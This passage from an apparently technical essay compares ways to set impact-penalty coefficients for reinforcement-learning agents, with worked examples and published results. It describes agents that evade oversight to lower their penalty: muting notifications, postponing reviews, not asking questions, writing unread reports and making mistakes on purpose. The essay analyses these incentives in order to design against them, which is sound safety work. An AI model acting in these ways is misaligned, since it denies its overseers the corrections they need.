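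Small differences in the coefficient can matter as much within a single task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated ant trained with a fixed penalty of 1 earned its reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) sets only an upper limit on the coefficient in advance for each of five environments. During deployment, the coefficient starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds its cost budget and falls after one that stays under it. Agents with this adjustment had lower average costs than agents without it in all five environments, but ended up earning less reward in four.

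The clearest case for impact penalties is *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which tuned its settings on one SafeLife task and kept them for three others. The amount of protection and the effect on task performance both varied widely. On pattern creation with spawners, the penalized agent earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward in 67% of the steps. On the harder pattern-creation task without spawners, it earned less than the unpenalized agent and took about 780 steps per episode instead of 472. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that their penalty did much worse on levels with spawners because the random cells there bring large penalties soon after an episode begins, whatever the agent does. These penalties discourage the agent from starting new episodes and outweigh the task reward.

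These results show that a coefficient rarely transfers between tasks, but they don't show that the timing of corrections is the reason, because nobody in these experiments learned anything about what the principals wanted. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the scale of rewards and penalties, which the rule in step three would correct with a single λ per task. The goal in the torque and cost experiments was also to stay within a limit, not to account for the value of a lost option. The only evidence for the effect of timing is the arithmetic of the two-phase example.

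### The case for a constant

A constant coefficient is simple and easy to check. A reviewer can read one number, repeat the tests with it and know that the deployed agent faces the same penalty. If the coefficient changes during operation, the reviewer also has to check the rule that changes it, the data behind the rule and how the agent behaves across the whole range of values.

Theory also gives some support for a constant coefficient. Turner and colleagues consider a designer who knows only the average time until a correction. The distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to that average makes a correction equally likely at every step. Under that distribution, the coefficient in their model is constant, and the best policy doesn't depend on how long the agent has been waiting. This also turns a problem with hidden information, which is very hard to solve in general, into an ordinary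 planning problem that computers can solve efficiently. A designer who has no review dates and no reason to expect the rate of correction to change should therefore hold the coefficient constant until a question is settled.

Coefficients that adjust themselves also have problems. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes how learned multipliers oscillate and overshoot, so that agents break their constraints during training. The usual update adds up past violations, so the multiplier is still low when violations begin and stays high for a while after they stop. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce the oscillation, tested so far only in simulation. A coefficient that follows the counted rate of corrections doesn't react to the agent's violations,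 so it may not behave the same way, but any rule that reacts to recent data can lag behind events.

The strongest argument for a constant is that the agent can't influence it. If λ depends on how often people correct the agent, an agent that receives fewer corrections incurs a smaller penalty. For a shortcut worth 0.6G in the file store, a counted correction rate of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.83G, and the agent refuses the shortcut. A counted rate of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.09G, and the agent takes the shortcut for a net gain of 0.51G. If the designers recompute the coefficient during training, training will favour any habit that happens to keep corrections out of the count, even if the agent doesn't plan it. Such habits include writing reports so long that nobody reads them and asking users to raise problems where they aren't counted.

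A constant may also err towards caution when the rate is unknown. As step four showed, a weight computed from the average rate is higher than the average of the weights, so a designer who uses the average rate and never revises it sets the penalty too high. Naiff and Goel argue that overstating an action's impact is the safer mistake, since it makes the agent less useful but not less safe. But a constant is cautious only if corrections come no faster than the designer assumed. In the two-phase example, the constant was too low exactly when people were most likely to want something back. A designer who wants caution at every rate has to tune for the fastest one she thinks plausible, or use a weight of 1.

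How much the agent loses through that caution depends on when the correction arrives. Turner and colleagues also scored their gridworld agents on the reverse of the intended objective, as if the principals had turned out to want the crate in the corner or the person bumped into. The agent with the AUP penalty did worse than the unpenalized agent by only 2 and 20, a small fraction of its advantage on the intended objective. The loss was small because the correction came after ten steps, and the agent could then still do what it had held back from. It would lose more if the correction took a thousand steps, because it would hold back for all of them.

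The loss from a constant coefficient grows with the square of the error in the weight, so small errors cause little loss. If the designer tunes for a rate of 0.01 and the true rate is 0.02 or 0.005, the average loss is about 0.014G per shortcut, a quarter of the early loss in the two-phase example. When corrections come quickly compared with how fast options lose their value, even large changes in the rate add little loss. At γ = 0.999, tuning for 0.01 when the true rate is 0.1 gives a loss of 0.003G. In these cases a constant is the better choice, because almost any scheme for adjusting the coefficient would take more effort to build and check than the avoided loss would justify.

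When the correction rate falls fifty-fold, as in the file store, the choice between a constant and an adjustable coefficient depends on whether the agent can affect the count of corrections. Suppose the true chance of a correction is 0.05 per step, but the agent can lower the counted rate to 0.001. An adjustable coefficient then loses 0.275G per shortcut on average, more than three times the constant's worst loss in the same example. A designer who can't rule out the agent affecting the count should keep the constant and accept that the agent will be too careful later on.

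## Changing the coefficient while the agent operates

A designer can change the coefficient while the agent operates by starting with a very strict value and relaxing it, adjusting it after each observed loss, or recomputing it from a running estimate of how fast corrections arrive. Only the last method uses the timing of corrections directly.

All three need a penalty that can change after training. If designers subtract the penalty from the training reward, the coefficient λ becomes part of the trained policy, and changing it requires retraining the agent. Applying the penalty when the agent chooses an action avoids this. The agent proposes several actions and scores them, a separate program subtracts λ times the measured penalty D from each score, and the agent takes the action with the highest result. λ can then change from one step to the next.

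### Starting strict and relaxing

Alexander Turner, the first author of the 2019 AUP paper, posts on the AI Alignment Forum as TurnTrout. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, gives an agent an impact allowance R and has it choose the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact / R

R is therefore 1/λ. The agent does nothing when R is tiny and ignores its impact when R is huge. The designer starts with a small R and raises it until the agent does something useful.

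The agent switches to a plan with more impact once R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. The post illustrates this with paid chores, where hours stand for impact and dollars for utility. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but its three extra hours earn only $25, so it is the better choice only for someone who values their time at less than about $8.33 an hour. As R increases, the agent therefore switches to a high-impact plan later than you would expect from the plan's average return.

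The designer wants the plans she would accept to win well before any catastrophe does. TurnTrout calls this gap a buffer. With a buffer of b, a catastrophe can't win until R is at least 1 + b times the value by which an acceptable plan has won. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a buffer of b exists whenever

(smallest catastrophic impact / largest reasonable impact) × (best reasonable utility − worst reasonable utility) ≥ 1 + b

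In his example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. The product of 10 and 0.3 is 3, so the buffer is 2.

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7, while catastrophes have an impact of at least 10. At λ = 0.3, the best reasonable plan is worth at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so no plan with a utility below 0.4 can beat it. A catastrophe is worth at most 1 − 10λ, which is positive only if λ is below 0.1. When λ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent is therefore useful and won't choose a catastrophe. The designer can't skip that range if she never cuts λ by more than a factor of three at once.

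A tighter calculation compares the catastrophe with the worst acceptable plan instead of with doing nothing. With this comparison, the catastrophe scores higher only if 1 − 10λ is more than 0.4 − λ, which requires λ below about 0.067. The safe range then spans a factor of 4.5. The post describes this as 4.5-buffering, though the buffer is 3.5 by the post's own definition.

TurnTrout warns that a proven buffer doesn't make the first step safe, because the buffer is only a ratio. Suppose the designer measures impact in units a hundred times larger, so that reasonable plans score up to 0.01 and catastrophes 0.1. The buffer hasn't changed, but if she starts at R = 1 because it looks modest, a catastrophe can be worth 0.9 to the agent and the best reasonable plan only about 0.7. The agent could then choose a catastrophe on its first run.

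He proposes starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. The first increase doubles R and each later one raises it by a smaller proportion, so a buffer of 1 is enough. If a reasonable plan has the impact of a thousand paperclips, this could take over three thousand increases, while doubling R each time would take about twelve. Starting with R a thousand times too low adds only ten doublings, so a designer has little reason to guess high.

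This partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that a designer reducing the coefficient has little idea how fast to lower it. She still has to run the agent long enough at each value to notice harm. Ruling out a harm rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 harmless steps, and if people usually notice damage a hundred steps after it happens, she should wait another hundred steps before the next cut.

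A commenter on the post preferred a hard limit on impact, objecting that a plan with enormous impact and even greater utility would win at any allowance. TurnTrout replied that utility is bounded, which rules out such plans. In the invented units, a hard limit would also permit the catastrophe at R = 10, whereas with the subtracted penalty, a catastrophe with a utility of 1 beats the best reasonable plan only above R = 30.

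The buffer is much weaker against a catastrophe that the impact measure scores low. Step three described a harm with an H of 5 and a D of only 0.01. If a plan with that D has a utility of 1, the agent takes it as soon as R passes 0.01, long before any reasonable plan with an impact of 1 becomes attractive. Relaxing the penalty slowly doesn't help, because the agent would still take the harmful plan first.

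Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent is effective, which makes them less likely to deploy one that isn't cautious enough. Like the search for β in the future-task method, this procedure ends at about the strictest value that still lets the agent work. That value depends on the size of the task reward. If the principals later check the agent's work more or less often, the procedure doesn't adjust λ again.

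### Adjusting to observed losses

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, lets λ move in both directions. At each step, the main agent proposes actions with a utility for each. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, also score every action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest utility after the penalty, and once somebody has observed the loss, a number from 0 to 1, a program sets

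λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept and η is the step size. With both at 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady on average when one step in ten causes a loss of 1.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or stays below it. Let Λ be the value of λ above which the agent always takes the default, and suppose the default never causes a loss. λ can't climb more than η above Λ, because there the losses stop and λ falls. But the total of all changes to λ is η times the total loss in excess of the target, so that excess has a limit too. If losses come to light after at most d steps, the average loss over the first n steps is at most

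α + ((Λ − λ(0)) / η + 1 + d) / n

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. With Λ = 1, λ starting at 0 and the same α and η, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.11 if feedback is immediate and 0.21 if feedback is delayed by 100 steps. If the delay is 1,000 steps, the bound is above 1 and does not exclude any outcome.

In the paper's worst case, which illustrates the extra terms, the agent chooses between a harmless default and a harmful action that it values more by 1. With the same numbers, it takes the harmful action 12 times in a row before λ is high enough to stop it. If each loss is reported 100 steps late, it takes the harmful action 112 times. Starting λ at Λ prevents the run of 12 when feedback is immediate, but only postpones the harm when there is a 100-step delay. The agent then takes the default for about 100 steps, until the reports of those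 harmless steps lower λ, and it takes the harmful action 112 times in a row before the reported losses raise λ enough to stop it.

The required λ depends on the overseers. If a harmful action gains the agent at most 1 in utility and its penalty is at least 0.5, a λ of 2 stops it. Errors in the overseers' scores can reduce that penalty by up to twice their total size, so errors totaling 0.1 may require a λ of 3.3. If the overseers barely distinguish the harmful action from the default and its penalty is 0.02, λ must be 50.

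Random errors in the observed loss average out over time, but systematic ones don't. If people notice only half of the losses, the rule brings the noticed rate down to 10% but leaves the true rate near 20%.

### Results in text games and a gridworld

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each monitoring one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. λ started at 0 with a step size of 0.1. Each figure below is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

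| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates are close to their targets in both games, but the loss of reward differs a lot. At the 10% target, the agent keeps 91% of the unpenalized reward in the first game and 76% in the second. Rewards in the first game vary by about 7 to 13 between runs, so the smaller differences in that game may be noise.

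These conditions also favoured the rule. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations, and those labels determined the default, the loss used to update λ and the final score. The loss was available immediately after every action, whereas the principals of a real agent will often learn about a loss late or not at all.

An appendix compares the rule with AUP at a fixed coefficient. The agent crosses a 10 by 12 grid where the numbers of eight animal species rise and fall over a 50-step cycle of seasons. It causes a loss whenever it ends a step in a cell with animals. Both methods use the same AUP-style penalty. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent caused a loss on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. With an adjustable λ and a target loss rate of 22.5%, it caused a loss on 22.9% of steps and earned 70. The standard deviation of the loss rate between runs was 0.1 percentage points with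 the adjustable λ and 1.3 with the fixed one.

To illustrate the behaviour, Overman and Bayati ran both agents for 70 steps on the same summer grid and the same winter grid. In summer, the adjustable agent did less harm than the fixed one (61 against 88). In winter, when animals were scarce, it explored 36 cells instead of 19 and did more harm (55 against 19). Its total harm was slightly higher (116 against 107). The proof assumes that the default action is harmless, which doesn't strictly hold here because the default was standing still, and that can apparently cause a loss if animals appear in the agent's cell.

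Unlike the seasons, which change how often harm occurs, the two-phase file store of the previous section changes how soon anyone discovers it. The rule would do fairly well there, since complaints would push λ up early and their absence would let it drift down later. But λ wouldn't stop at the right charge. If nobody complained, it would fall below zero and reward the agent for departing from the default. A designer should set a floor for λ at zero or higher.

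### Why a reaction to losses comes too late

Overman and Bayati say that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They recommend also checking individual actions for such risks.

Suppose a dangerous opportunity comes up once in a thousand steps and λ starts at 0.57. The rule lowers λ by 0.01 on each step without a loss, so λ reaches zero after 57 steps, and the agent faces no penalty when the opportunity comes. One loss in a thousand steps averages 0.1%, far below the 10% target, so the guarantee holds throughout.

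After the loss, λ rises by 0.09. This gives a little protection to the next object of the kind, but it doesn't help if the agent has broken the only vase. A reactive rule can work for harms that are common, individually small and quick to notice, but the irreversible actions that most need a penalty usually cause harm that is rare, large and slow to notice.

For a lost option, the delay is also the time until somebody wants the object back, which is the arrival time from step two. The proof requires a maximum delay, and there is none if corrections come at random.

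A designer could set the target to zero, so that λ rises after every loss. With the numbers above and immediate feedback, at most eleven losses can then occur. But eleven may be far too many if the losses are irreversible, and λ never falls again.

### Penalties that adjust during training

The Lagrange multipliers from the previous section, which keep an agent's costs within a budget, follow nearly the same rule. They rise in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the budget and fall when the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes such a multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that common methods of this kind are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, which corresponds to η.

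Measuring costs more accurately wouldn't remove the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for an agent whose behaviour is fixed, the exact best multiplier is zero while the average cost is under the budget and jumps to its maximum once the cost goes over. With a budget of 25, the best multiplier is zero at a cost of 24.9 and the highest allowed at 25.1. A designer therefore can't find the right intermediate multiplier by observing a fixed agent. The paper adds terms to the calculation to smooth the jump.

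Augmented Lagrangian methods add a second penalty, with strength ρ, that grows with the square of the excess. According to *CSPO* (2026), these methods start penalizing the agent before it reaches the limit, when the constrained quantity comes within λ/ρ of it. With λ at 2 and ρ at 10, the penalty starts 0.2 below the limit. But ρ also sets how fast λ grows, so λ can rise sharply and oscillate, and designers often have to tune ρ for each task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each situation its own multiplier and raises ρ when violations are large, to make up for the multiplier's delayed response.

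*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest match to starting strict. The agent observes its total cost so far in the episode, and the penalty starts when that total passes the limit. At regular intervals, the algorithm checks the highest total among recent episodes. If it is below the limit, the algorithm cuts λ by 5%, down to a floor. Otherwise λ stays the same. Halving λ takes fourteen cuts, so each step is much smaller than the factor of three in TurnTrout's example.

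Jiang and colleagues also derive a sufficient value of λ. Suppose the best policy earns 90 when it ignores the limit and 80 when it never exceeds it, the limit is 2, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it. Then any λ of at least (90 − 80) / (0.05 × 2) = 100 is sufficient. The formula divides the agent's gain from exceeding the limit by the amount of violation the designer tolerates, and it doesn't include the timing of corrections. They say that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each environment.

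These methods suit costs that build up, because the agent can track how close it is to the limit. For example, a robot that passes through pits on its way to a goal can count them. A one-time harm, such as breaking a vase, leaves the agent with no running total to track. The designer can limit something countable, such as the number of folders the agent may delete in a day, but must then choose that number.

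### Recomputing the arrival weight

Step three gives the charge on an irreversible action as H + w × G, and step four estimates the arrival rate behind w. A program can put them together while the agent runs:

1. For each kind of question, such as whether anyone wants the old project folders, it counts the corrections so far and the steps during which the question was open.
2. It updates the expected rate and the arrival weight w, using the principals' discount factor. If a review has a date T steps away, it uses γ^T.
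3. It charges H + w × G for each option that is still open, and drops w × G once somebody has settled the question.

This schedule is a new derivation, not a published method, and it has no experiments behind it.

In the file store, with a gain from learning of 0.4 and a D of 0.5, the right λ is 0.67 while the staff check closely and 0.07 after they mostly stop. Suppose the program starts with a prior worth one correction in 100 steps, and the staff make ten corrections in the first 200 steps. The expected rate is then 0.037 and λ is 0.63. In the next 1,000 steps, the staff make one correction. The early corrections still weigh heavily, so the expected rate is 0.009 and λ is 0.38, hardly better than the constant of 0.40. If the program keeps its prior but counts only the last 500 steps, and the staff made no corrections in that time, λ is 0.11. Counting fewer recent steps lets λ follow real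 changes faster, but it also lets the agent influence the count faster.

Under this schedule, an agent can also lower its charge by receiving fewer corrections, which is the more serious fault raised in the previous section. In the meadow example, the charge of 2.16 makes the agent wait, which is worth 10.4 to it. If the agent could stop the report, the charge would disappear and building would be worth 11.4, so the agent would gain 1. The company would lose 1.16, the value of the information.

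Unlike the penalized agent, a planner that expects to learn counts the payoff from the later, better decision as its own, so it has no such incentive.

If shortcut values are spread evenly between zero and G, an agent facing a charge of 0.83G earns 0.014G per shortcut offered, net of the charge. At 0.09G it earns 0.41G. Lowering the chance of a correction from 0.05 to 0.001 per step therefore gains the agent about 0.40G for every later shortcut, while its principals lose about 0.34G.

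The agent can lower the penalty without disabling anything. If it gets a review postponed from ten steps away to a hundred, the penalty falls from 0.90G to 0.37G, and it can take a shortcut worth 0.6G that it would otherwise refuse. Asking a question raises the penalty. With the rate from step four, an open question has a weight of about 0.17. If the agent asks it and people usually reply within ten steps, the weight rises to 0.91, so an agent trained under this schedule would learn not to ask.

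### Charging at the rate that would have held anyway

The obvious fix is to compute the rate as if the agent had done nothing. Impact penalties already need a baseline like this, and the three baselines that Turner and colleagues discuss lead to quite different rules here.

With a starting-state baseline, the designer fixes the rate at the value measured on the first day. The agent can't influence it, but the coefficient is constant again and doesn't adjust to real changes.

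A stepwise baseline uses the rate that would hold if the agent did nothing at the current step. This leaves a loophole, because the agent can mute the staff's notifications at one step and delete a folder at the next. When it deletes the folder, doing nothing would also leave the notifications muted, so the penalty is 0.09G.

An inaction baseline uses the rate that would hold if the agent had never acted. Muting then doesn't change the rate, so the charge for the folder stays at 0.83G. In the meadow, the charge stays at 2.16 even if the agent stops the report, so the agent gains nothing by doing so. The charge can still fall if the staff get busy for unrelated reasons.

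This removes the reward for avoiding correction but doesn't penalize it, so the agent will still mute if muting benefits it for some other reason, such as avoiding interruptions that slow it down. Muting needs its own penalty, and a comparison over a single step makes that penalty too small, as with the off-switch in the 2019 gridworlds. With ten folders open, doing nothing for one step only delays the muting by a step, which is worth about 0.44G, while the actual loss on those folders is about 7.4G. Turner and colleagues addressed this by using a model to follow both courses of action several steps ahead and compare where they end up.

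An agent should also accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down, and it should be similarly neutral about corrections. An agent that earned more reward when people corrected it more often might make mistakes on purpose. Under the inaction baseline, the agent gains nothing by making corrections more or less frequent.

It is harder to estimate how often people would have settled questions if the agent had never acted. Many corrections are reactions to something the agent did. Without its actions, nobody would have complained, and a designer who counts complaints would conclude that the rate is zero and the charge should be too. She should count only the questions that people settle unprompted. In step four's logs, people settled 12 questions in 6,000 open steps. If they settled five of those unprompted, the rate is 0.0008 and the weight falls from 0.17 to 0.08.

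That lower weight creates a difficulty with questions. If asking doesn't change the penalty, the agent has no penalty to avoid by staying silent, but it also has little reason to wait for the answer. A designer could instead always use the weight that would apply if the agent asked, which is 0.91 for any question somebody can answer in about ten steps. Staying silent then no longer lowers the penalty, and the designer only needs to know reply times. However, people may face a great many questions.

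The inaction baseline can also stop matching the true rate. Suppose the staff stop checking because the agent has done well for months. If they had kept tidying the files themselves, they would still be settling questions about old folders every day, so the baseline rate stays at 0.05 while the true rate is 0.001. The agent is then charged for ruling out corrections that nobody will make and misses about two thirds of the available gain, like the agent in the previous section whose charge stayed at 0.83G. The designer has to decide whether trust that the agent has earned should count as its influence on the rate.

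Two simpler measures avoid some of the estimation. First, the principals can answer open questions at random, which sets a known minimum answer rate that the agent can't change. If each question has a 0.01 chance of being answered per step, the weight is at least 0.50, but with fifty folders open, somebody has to answer a question every other step on average. Second, the designer can let the estimate raise the charge automatically but require a person to approve every reduction. In the file store, that means about one approval, when the staff stop checking, and the approver can ask why they stopped.

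### The procedures compared

| Procedure | What the designer needs to know | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start strict and relax | Impact of catastrophes relative to reasonable plans, the range of reasonable utilities, and an impact small enough to start from | No catastrophe before a reasonable plan, if each step stays within the buffer | Catastrophes that the measure scores low; changes in how fast people correct the agent |
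| Adjust to observed losses | The loss after each action, a default that causes none, and an acceptable average loss | Average loss approaches the target or stays below it, more slowly when losses come to light late | Rare or one-off losses; losses nobody notices |
| Adjust to a cost budget in training | A measurable cost, a budget, and a starting value, floor or learning rate | The best policy stays within the limit if λ is high enough | Oscillation; tuning for each task; harms that give no warning |
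| Recompute the arrival weight | G, D, H, the principals' discount factor and the current arrival rate | The right charge, if the estimates are right and the agent can't influence them | The agent gains by making corrections rarer or later, and pays more for asking |
| Recompute it as if the agent had never acted | The same, with the rate that would have held without the agent | The agent can't lower its charge by avoiding correction | The rate is hard to estimate; the charge can stay too high once people trust the agent; avoiding correction needs a separate charge |
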